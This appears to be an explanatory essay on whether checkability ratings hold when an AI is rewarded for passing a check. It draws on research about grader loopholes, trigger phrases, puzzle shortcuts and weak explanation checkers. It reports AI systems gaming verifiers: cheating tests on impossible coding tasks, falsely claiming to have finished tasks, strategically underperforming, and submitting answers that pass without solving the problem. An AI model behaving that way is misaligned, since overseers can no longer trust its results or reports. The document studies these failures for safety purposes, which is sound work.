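# Whether a decision stays checkable when the decider is rewarded for passing the check

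## Checkability ratings and what they leave out

The checkability of a decision is how reliably and easily someone can find out whether it was right. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in about a minute, whereas confirming that a new diet does people good takes more than a year. Researchers and planners rate tasks this way when they choose which work to hand to artificial intelligence (AI) first, because they reason that an organisation can tolerate errors that it finds quickly and easily. Most of what they know about how often errors are found comes from people and systems that were trying to get the answer right. It is an open question how well these ratings hold for an AI system that is rewarded for passing the check instead.

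The *decider* is the person, organisation or AI system whose decision is checked. The *check*, which researchers often call a verifier, is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the decision, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, a second AI model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. The check stands in for a *true standard*, which is what its designers care about. A *checkability rating* estimates how reliably the check tells right decisions from wrong ones and how much time and money it takes.

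One argument for putting checkable work first is that it is easier to train AI on. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kind of attempt that scored well. An automatic check can supply those scores. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the feature that best predicts which work the new systems will automate, provided the environment allows fresh starts, many attempts and an automatic reward. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) applies a rating along these lines to the job tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It gives zero to tasks that need substantial physical work and has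 a language model score the rest for how well reinforcement learning could teach them. Sparse or delayed feedback lowers a task's score but doesn't rule it out. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant who formats tables and low for a chief sustainability officer who has to weigh what stakeholders said.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability among the traits that should determine who gets a task, along with reversibility, or how far the result can be undone. Under its rule of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if the outcome can be checked precisely. If it can't, the delegator splits the task until each piece can be checked by something like a formal proof or an automated test. Highly verifiable work allows what the paper calls "trustless" delegation, while work that is hard to check needs a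 delegatee who has already earned trust.

A task is good to train on when a system can attempt it thousands of times against a fast automatic check, but those conditions also make it easier to find where the check is wrong.

Checkable tasks may not be the ones most worth delegating. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research done largely through AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. Reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning first, and under a deadline the reviewer skims. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of doing a job against the effort of checking the AI's version. Limited time can push the worker to delegate more and check less, and a worker who overrates the AI delegates too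 much.

### What goes into a rating

Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), a solution can be checked in a few seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdict tracks solution quality as closely as possible (low noise), and the check can rank solutions by degree rather than only pass or fail them. He adds that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some of the checking in advance. His examples are an answer key, which makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and test cases with ample coverage, which spare a reviewer from reading the code.

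Speed, scale and ranking describe how convenient the check is to use, and only low noise describes how often it is wrong. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 checks on robot behaviour, distinguishes *availability* (the resources a verdict takes, how early it comes and how often one can ask for it) from *credibility* (how much one can infer about the task from a high score). Across the four families of check in the survey, credibility falls as availability rises. A rating that combines the two can therefore rise while the check becomes less trustworthy.

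The effort needed to check an answer also varies within a task, so a single figure for the task can mislead. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats this effort as a property of the particular claim. In a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, one clue may be enough to refute "the Dane owns the dog", while another wrong answer may take several clues together. The effort is roughly the smallest number of clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. An average over the whole puzzle hides the wrong answers that are hard to refute, and a process that rewards passing will tend to favour those answers.

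A check can accept a wrong decision (a *wrong pass*, or false positive) or reject a right one (a *wrong rejection*, or false negative). *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, calls for a program that is almost certain to avoid both. A wrong rejection wastes good work, and usually somebody complains, but a wrong pass is harder to notice because it looks just like a success.

Tasks get low checkability ratings for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks whose goals are clear but where success is hard to confirm. Some answers are merely laborious to check. Fact-checking an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Others are slow to check, like the diet. Research ideas may be slower still, since even peer review often cannot tell how much an idea will matter, according to an argument reported in *three years of progress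 in 500 lines of code*. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses terms from computational complexity to distinguish tasks that become easy to check once the checker has an extra piece of information, called a certificate, from tasks that have no efficient check at all.

Money and patience can make up for checks that are laborious or slow, but they help much less when the checkers' judgement is bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem. It calls a task *crisp* if experts reliably agree on the right answer and *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise (anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus). On the *hard-to-supervise* ones, human judgement is systematically flawed, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether without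 evidence for it. *LLM verification* (2025) rates checking as taking few resources where the ground truth is human judgement and many where it is a fact about the outside world. That is right about the resources, but checking by a confident reviewer who is reliably mistaken also takes few, so a task can get a good rating because of such reviewers.

### From answers to decisions

Researchers have measured checks mostly on answers to questions with a known solution and on *patches*, which are changes to a program's code. They can mark both in bulk, and they can often build a second, stricter scorer to stand in for the true standard. A decision to grant someone access to a file, or to approve a loan, differs because it takes effect outside the text. But the check works only on what the decider submits and what an instrument or database recorded, so in that respect a decision reaches its check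 in the same form as an answer does. A wrong decision can pass if its records are satisfactory, just as a wrong answer can slip past an answer key.

The record used to check a decision can also be unreliable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) sets out what has to go right between a request and a safe result. The agent (an AI system that takes actions) must interpret the request correctly, the person asking must have the authority to ask, current conditions must permit each action, the action must take effect as expected, and somebody must observe the final state and its side effects. Automatic checks are strongest where the state is structured, as with database fields or transaction receipts. But an agent working on a website may make the visible page look right while modifying the wrong account, and a laboratory sensor can report a plausible number after a calibration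 fault. An agent may also change the thing being evaluated, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. An error rate from marked answers covers hardly any of these failures, so for decisions it is probably closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

### Three deciders

Whether a published error rate applies also depends on where the wrong decisions came from. An *honest decider* tries to be right and sometimes fails. Its mistakes, called *honest errors* here, arise without regard to the check, which catches some share of them. Ratings usually rest on honest errors, but the share caught varies somewhat even among honest deciders. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found on two standard sets of programming problems that a model's accuracy was closely correlated with its rate of wrong passes, with weaker models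 having higher rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same link on three other sets. An error rate that holds for one honest decider may therefore make the check look more reliable than it is for a weaker one.

A *selected decider* comes out of a process that keeps whatever passes the check, either through training or repeated tries. It need not intend anything. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the mechanism for AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice but rewards the errors they miss as much as correct work, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. They argue this from how training works, not from an experiment, but the argument needs few assumptions beyond a fallible reviewer.

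An *adversarial decider* deliberately seeks a wrong decision that the check will accept. Tomašev and colleagues say most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which leading models strategically underperformed on evaluations or detected that they were being evaluated. According to developers' own 2026 figures, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

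Figures like these do not show whether a decider plans to cheat or picked up the habit because cheating was rewarded in training, since the two can behave in just the same way. The difference matters a great deal for blame but rather less for the value of a pass, because either kind of decider can produce *exploitable errors*, wrong passes that it can find and reproduce. Both cases count as *optimizing against a check*. The result, a higher score without meeting the true standard any better, is usually called *reward hacking*.

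### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than AI. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a measure M, and admits every case in which M reaches some threshold. A check with a pass mark is the same arrangement. They distinguish four ways for the link to fail, and Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* supplies the basketball examples here:

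- *Regressional*: M equals G plus noise, so choosing a high M also chooses lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, yet a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
- *Extremal*: very high values of M lie outside the region where anyone observed the link. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- *Causal*: pushing on M does not move G. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
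- *Adversarial*: another agent, with aims of its own, responds to the measure. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras.

Regressional failure requires only a pass mark, so it occurs with honest deciders too. Selection and training add extremal failure by pushing work into regions where nobody has compared the check with the true standard, and causal failure whenever something other than quality raises the score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes these categories, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not resemble what the original law was about. The complaint about breadth has some force for anyone designing a check, because adversarial cases can need different checks. A tape measure catches a basketball hopeful who lies about his height, but inspecting a cobra breeder's dead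 cobras does not catch him, because they are real.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. The tail determines whether over-optimizing is useless for the goal (a weak Goodhart's law) or actively harmful to it (a strong one). Long tails, in which very large gaps are rare but possible, make harm more likely, and the average error is a poor guide to whether the tail is long.

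Older evidence may also understate the adversarial form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a system optimizes against a model that predicts approval. It left out adversarial effects because systems at the time were not capable enough to produce them, and warned that its results might not hold for systems that were. The cheating figures from 2026 suggest that systems have at least begun to reach that capability.

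### One rating, three results

Suppose a check accepts every right decision and 5% of wrong ones, and the decider can get 60 decisions out of 100 right. If it submits one honest answer for each, the check passes the 60 right decisions and 2 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 3% of the decisions that pass (2 of 62) are wrong.

Now suppose the decider can try up to 20 different wrong proposals on each of the 40 cases it cannot solve, stopping at the first pass, and that the check's errors are independent. The chance that all 20 proposals fail is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, so about 26 of the 40 cases (64%) end in a wrong pass. If the decider instead knows one kind of wrong proposal that always passes, it uses that kind every time and all 40 cases end in a wrong pass.

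| How the decider proceeds | Passes | Wrong passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest submission each | 62 | 2 | 3% |
| Up to 5 wrong proposals on each unsolved case | 69 | 9 | 13% |
| Up to 20 wrong proposals on each unsolved case | 86 | 26 | 30% |
| A known wrong form that always passes | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The rating stayed at 5% throughout. It can do so even if one form of mistake always passes the check, as long as honest mistakes seldom take that form. The delegator sees only the passes, so the decider appears to improve from 62 to 100.

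A stricter check helps in only some rows. If it accepted just 0.5% of wrong decisions, about 6% of passes would be wrong after 20 tries, down from 30%, but a decider with a form that always passes would still get all 40 wrong decisions through. Assuming that tries are independent can make a check look better or worse than it is, depending on the check, because many checks err systematically and give similar proposals the same verdict.

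Developers routinely resample in this way, having a model write solutions until one passes the tests, and they also use the passing solutions to train further models. Stroebl and colleagues show that because some wrong solutions pass the tests, the method's accuracy has a limit that more computing cannot raise. When they penalized wrong solutions that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

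### Where average accuracy is enough

The standards a delegator should require of a check therefore depend on its use. Wan and colleagues list four uses and order them by whether anything searches for ways to raise the score. In *curation*, the check selects which recorded demonstrations go into a training set. In *ranking*, it compares finished candidates, such as successive versions of a robot's control policy. As a *training reward*, it supplies the score that the policy learns to raise. As a *runtime gate*, it determines within milliseconds whether an action may go ahead.

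For curation and ranking, they ask for average accuracy. In curation, they want wrong passes and wrong rejections counted separately, because a wrong pass trains the system on a failure, while a wrong rejection only discards usable data. Ranking also needs calibration, meaning scores that match observed success rates. In both uses, the candidates were produced without access to the score, so their errors scatter and average out over a large collection, as in the first row of the table.

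Average accuracy fails as a standard for the other two uses because it weights each region of possible decisions by how often ordinary candidates fall there. If one honest mistake in a thousand takes a form that the check always accepts, that form barely affects the average, but a search that finds it can use it every time. The survey therefore requires that a training reward or a gate have no exploitable region at all. A *hackability rate*, the share of tasks on which a named attacker finds a wrong answer that the check accepts, comes closer to measuring this than any agreement rate.

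The uses are less distinct than the ordering suggests. Ranking five finished policies is a mild form of selection, but picking the top scorer from thousands of attempts repeats the 20-try case on a larger scale. Conversely, a gate in front of a policy that is no longer being trained is exposed to much less search than one whose verdicts feed back into training. Wan and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for failure detectors hold for a frozen policy and weaken for a policy that trains against the detector. Every agreement rate they collected, for any of the four uses, came from candidates that nobody had optimized against the check.

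## Arithmetic and logic answers graded by fixed rules

Problems with known answers get some of the best checkability ratings of any work. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with a key and returns pass or fail. On ordinary attempts, these rule-based graders seldom accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and cite a precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based graders on mathematics, so at most about one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. The graders reject right answers far more often, accepting only 86% to 93% of them in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. Many of these errors come from notation. For example, a grader that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

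The few wrong answers that graders accept can follow a rule, which could make them exploitable. For example, one grader in the survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger.

### One planted error at a time

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on errors of this kind. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the answer exactly, so the researchers started with a perfect grader. In each run, they added one error pattern to this grader and trained a language model on the altered grader's verdicts. They also scored the same attempts with the perfect grader, so they could track true accuracy alongside the pass rate, but the model never received those scores.

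The experiments used two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and the larger OLMo3-7B, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The difficulty of the sums was set so that both models got roughly 20% right at first and about 90% after training with the perfect grader.

At each training step the model received 64 new sums and wrote four attempts at each. The grader gave every attempt a 1 or a 0. To calculate an attempt's *advantage*, the training program subtracted the average score of the four attempts from that attempt's score and divided the result by the spread of the four scores. Training then made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The model was given no worked solutions. If all four attempts got the same score, every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from that sum.

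Some of the planted errors were *random*, meaning that their probability depended only on whether the answer was right or wrong. For example, the grader might pass each wrong answer with a probability of 20%. Others were *systematic*, meaning that they depended on something in the response, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors by changing these features, but it has no such control over random ones. A systematic error that passes wrong answers becomes exploitable when the model produces the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

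The researchers trained each model for up to 500 steps, then tested it on 500 new sums. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were right. Before training, 20.6% of Qwen's attempts and 16.2% of OLMo's were right.

| Error planted in the grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20% of wrong answers pass at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 50% of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
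| 50% of right answers fail at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Right answers fail if they contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers pass if they contain "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Wrong answers pass if they contain "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random grading errors mostly delayed learning, but they could also lower the final result. OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the grader marked half its right answers wrong.

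Systematic wrong rejections also delayed learning without stopping it, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which confused the program that detected the language. Both then kept improving at arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues note that a model can't get around a grader that rejects every answer on a whole subject, because the model then gets no useful signal on that subject.

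Learning stalled because the grader passed near-misses. By about step 50 almost every attempt passed, so the four attempts at a sum nearly always got the same score. Accuracy held steady rather than falling, because getting close to the right sum takes much the same work as getting it exactly right. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the true answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably pushes the model toward estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

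The same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both words guaranteed a pass, but the models were more than 50% accurate when the trigger was "Certainly" and close to 0% accurate when it was "python". With "Certainly", a typical response opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. Since the response would pass regardless, there was no pressure for the arithmetic to get better or worse. With "python", the rest of the answer changed too, and the model wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054.

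Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would have had under the perfect grader. It is positive when these attempts tend to be better than other attempts at the same sum, and negative when they tend to be worse. The second factor is how often the trigger appears before training, because training can only reinforce what the model already writes.

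They tested the idea with about 60 short phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's attempts. Each phrase served as the trigger in a training run of its own. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
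| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a perfect grader. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear with wrong answers, so it faded out and did almost no harm. "Reason step by" also tended to appear with wrong answers, but it was common enough to spread anyway. This phrase came from the instructions, and the model ended up copying the instructions repeatedly without giving an answer.

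Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning. Computing it takes a perfect grader and a list of the triggers, and anyone with both could repair the faulty grader. The result also depends on the decider. When the researchers trained a Qwen model that already followed instructions, it never wrote "python", and the "python" error had practically no effect on it.

### Unreliable triggers and occasional true grading

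The researchers also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the perfect grader.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage is calculated from the perfect grader's scores, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. More likely, the trigger stopped being the best way to pass. A right sum always passes, and these models can learn to get roughly 90% of sums right. A trigger that always works beats that rate, but one that works 80% of the time eventually falls behind it, and one that works half the time falls far short. If this is correct, an unreliable loophole is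 harmless only where honest work can succeed more often than the loophole does. If honest work succeeded at most 30% of the time on a task, a trigger that worked half the time would still be worth using.

Another remedy was to use the perfect grader again on some steps. For the errors that caused plateaus, using it on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, because they learned to combine it with correct working. Nearly everything they wrote therefore passed the faulty grader, so a pass no longer indicated that an answer was right.

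### What the J index predicts

There is a theory of random errors, and it explains why they do so little damage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the wrong-pass and wrong-rejection rates as two probabilities, here called w and r. A right answer then passes with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability w. The difference between them is

J = 1 − w − r.

A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader that tosses a coin has J = 0. Training compares attempts with one another, so any score that right and wrong answers receive alike cancels out, and J measures what remains of the signal. In the simplest version of the theory, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

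−η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the scores. Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls, and its size affects only the speed. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on programming tasks and flipping the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the tasks at first. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 20.8% with J = 1, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. At J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when they were all wrong passes. The runs support the claim about direction, but they don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Gaps remained when the runs ended, and the researchers leave the final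 outcome open.

J is misleading when a model can exploit the grader's errors. One grader accepted wrong answers that contained "reason step by", a phrase that appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's attempts when about 84% of its attempts were wrong. Even if every attempt with the phrase was wrong, the grader accepted only about 15% of wrong answers (12.8 out of 84). It rejected no right ones, so its J was at least about 0.85, yet the model trained with it scored 2%. OLMo did much better with two graders that passed wrong answers at random, although their J was lower. It reached 89.7% with the grader that passed 20% of wrong answers (J = 0.80) and 87.4% with the one that passed half (J = 0.50).

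Measuring J again during training would not solve the problem. As the model learns the trigger, w rises toward 1 and J falls toward 0. But if a grader never rejects a right answer, r = 0 and J = 1 − w, which cannot be negative. Under the theory, accuracy could then stall but never fall, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6% with the "python" trigger.

The theory probably fails here because it treats correct answers as something the model can simply produce more often, whereas training reinforces a way of working. Early in training, working through the sum passed the check about one time in five, while writing mock code passed every time. J does not capture that difference because it averages over all correct and all incorrect answers. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

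### Which errors are "good enough"

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on basic programming problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, the grader sometimes reversed its verdicts on all attempts at a problem at once. When this happened up to 20% of the time, the model's average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0% it reached with correct verdicts. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The margins of error allow a loss of nearly three points at 20%. At 40%, the best score in each run was about eight points lower on average.

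The reason is the same as for J. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability p, on average 1 − 2p of the signal remains, or 0.4 at 30% noise. These errors average out because the reversal is decided at random each time a problem comes up, whereas a fixed loophole gives the same wrong verdict every time. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". The title's claim therefore covers only random errors, and even for those it depends on how the errors are distributed. Reversing verdicts separately for each attempt, at a rate of 10%, lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

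They also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass, and its errors were not random. With a larger judge, the best score was 87.1%. With a smaller one, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That looks like optimizing against the check, but there was only one run with each judge, and the researchers don't claim to have identified a particular exploit.

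Gupta and Joshi compare this with a study in which Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive". Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with the model's own mistakes, which lowered its score by 1.5 to 9.8 points, depending on how many keys were wrong. These errors are systematic but specific to particular questions, so the model can't learn a general trick from them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Wrong passes that the model can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse, random errors mostly slow learning, and errors that the model cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have only limited effects, as with some leaky software tests.

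This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family, which may be unusually tolerant of wrong rewards. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped at random, even though J was still 0.4.

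### A loophole nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues had added the loophole themselves, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found one in the checker for an existing set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The solver has to find a rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, one such rule is that trains with a red car go east.

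The checker applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that the labels are correct. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference solution, because the same rule can be worded in many ways. A list of statements such as "train0 is eastbound" also gets every label right, although it explains nothing and couldn't be applied to a new train. Some models submitted such lists. GPT-5-mini listed the eastbound trains, and GPT-5 once made its list look like a rule, under which a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another, and so on.

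Helff and colleagues detect the trick by giving the trains and cars new names, leaving colours and other features unchanged, and applying the submitted answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

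They gave 1,000 puzzles each to a range of models. Eight models that had not been trained by reinforcement on checkable answers, or that the researchers presumed had not, produced no shortcuts at all. A rating based on those 8,000 answers would have put the rate of this kind of wrong pass at zero. On the 250 hardest puzzles, the same checker gave very different results for three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family:

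| Model | Real solutions | Shortcuts | Share of passes that are shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 125 | 1 | under 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | about 110 | 59 | about 35% |
| GPT-5-nano | about 8 | 184 | about 96% |

Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder puzzles, where finding the rule takes the most work. They also became more common when the model had more computing time. Across the 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest effort setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest.

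This comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, and two of the three OLMo models in the study took no shortcuts even though they were trained with reinforcement learning. The third, which was trained that way for longer, took 13 shortcuts.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model identically except for the checker. The original check set the reward for one copy, and the renamed puzzles set it for the other. For the first copy, scores on the original check and on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept climbing while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near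 zero throughout.

Renaming closes this loophole completely, because any answer that depends on names will fail. Other loopholes may remain. An answer could still list the eastbound trains, describing each by its full set of colours and other features instead of its name. It would pass both checks as long as no westbound train matched a description.

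## Access decisions graded on the reasons given

The checker in the train puzzles accepted any answer that produced the right labels, whether or not the answer explained them. Access decisions raise the same problem. Software that guards email, files or cloud servers applies a written policy to allow or block each request, and an AI system may then write the explanation that goes into the log. That explanation can state the right decision but give the wrong reason for it. This matters because people act on the reason. A user whose request is blocked will change the wrong thing, and an administrator may relax the wrong rule.

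Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained language models to write such explanations. They could score the explanations exactly, because the policy is a short program. It consists of an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines the decision. Each request has ten features, including the tool it uses, the destination, the user's role and any earlier violations, and these can combine in 124,416 ways. A computer can therefore work out the decision for every possible request and identify which features affect it.

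The model receives the request, the full policy and a decision it did not make, and must explain that decision in two to four sentences.

### Which features justify a decision

Suppose a company's email policy blocks any confidential file sent to an outside address, blocks any file an intern sends to an outside address, and allows everything else. A staff member tries to send a confidential file to an outside address from a phone at night. The policy blocks the email, and would still block it if the sender, device or hour were different.

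A set of features is *sufficient* if the decision stays the same however the other features vary. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. "Confidential and outside" is a minimal sufficient reason. "Confidential, outside and at night" is sufficient but not minimal, because the hour makes no difference. "Confidential" alone is not sufficient, because staff may send such files to colleagues. If the sender were an intern, "intern and outside" would be a second minimal sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, develop this theory for programs that classify cases by yes-or-no features. They prove that every decision has at least one minimal sufficient reason, and note that some have a very large number.

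A fixed program scores an explanation by first picking out the features the explanation cites. *Precision* is the share of those features that belong to some minimal reason. *Recall* is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In the email example, citing the file and the address scores 1. Citing all five features gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/5, so it scores 0.57.

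### Seven weaker checks, audited before training

Checks on explanations are usually cruder than this. Arunkumar and colleagues imitated seven common shortcuts by altering one part of the exact check at a time:

- *Decision word*: the check looks only at whether the explanation states the right decision.
- *Sufficiency*: the check scores how nearly the cited features guarantee the decision, and ignores any unnecessary ones.
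- *Recall only*: the check scores how much of a minimal reason the explanation covers, and also ignores unnecessary features.
- *Misreading*: for each feature, the check has a 5%, 15% or 30% chance of getting wrong whether the explanation cites it.
- *Grouped features*: the check cannot tell certain related features apart.
- *Outdated policy*: the check uses a version of the policy with one rule missing.
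- *Language model judge*: a language model picks out the cited features in place of the fixed program.

Before training any model, the researchers tested these checks on explanations for which they had chosen the cited features. Some explanations were faithful, some gave half the reason, and some cited every feature. Others stated only the decision, gave the wrong decision or cited irrelevant features. The researchers compared each weaker check with the exact one in two ways.

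*Selection error* is how often the weaker check gives the worse of two explanations the higher score. It covers only pairs whose exact scores differ, and a tie on the weaker check counts as half an error. A check that ranks every pair correctly has a selection error of 0, and choosing by coin toss gives 0.5 on average. The *sign of the gap* shows whether the weaker check scores explanations too high on average (an *optimistic* check) or too low (a *pessimistic* one).

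In the email example, the sufficiency check ranks two explanations in the wrong order. An explanation that cites only the confidential file has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its exact score is 0.67, higher than the 0.57 for citing everything. The sufficiency check gives a full score for citing everything and a lower score for citing only the file.

In the audit, the sufficiency check had a selection error of 0.208. The decision-word check had a selection error of 0.504, because both faithful and unfaithful explanations usually state the right decision. An outdated policy caused a selection error of at most 0.042, even though the most important missing rule changed the decision on 10% of all possible requests.

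### Training against each check

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which had already learned from example explanations. At each of 150 steps, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The exact check also scored these explanations, but it affected training only in the control runs. The final test used 96 requests under four policies that the model had never seen. Before this training, the model's exact score on this test was 0.731.

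Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The selection errors and gaps come from a second audit on policies like those used in training, so they differ somewhat from the first audit's.

| Check used in training | Selection error | Average gap | Exact score after training | Steps with no signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
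| Decision word | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Misreading, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreading, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreading, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Grouped features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
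| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

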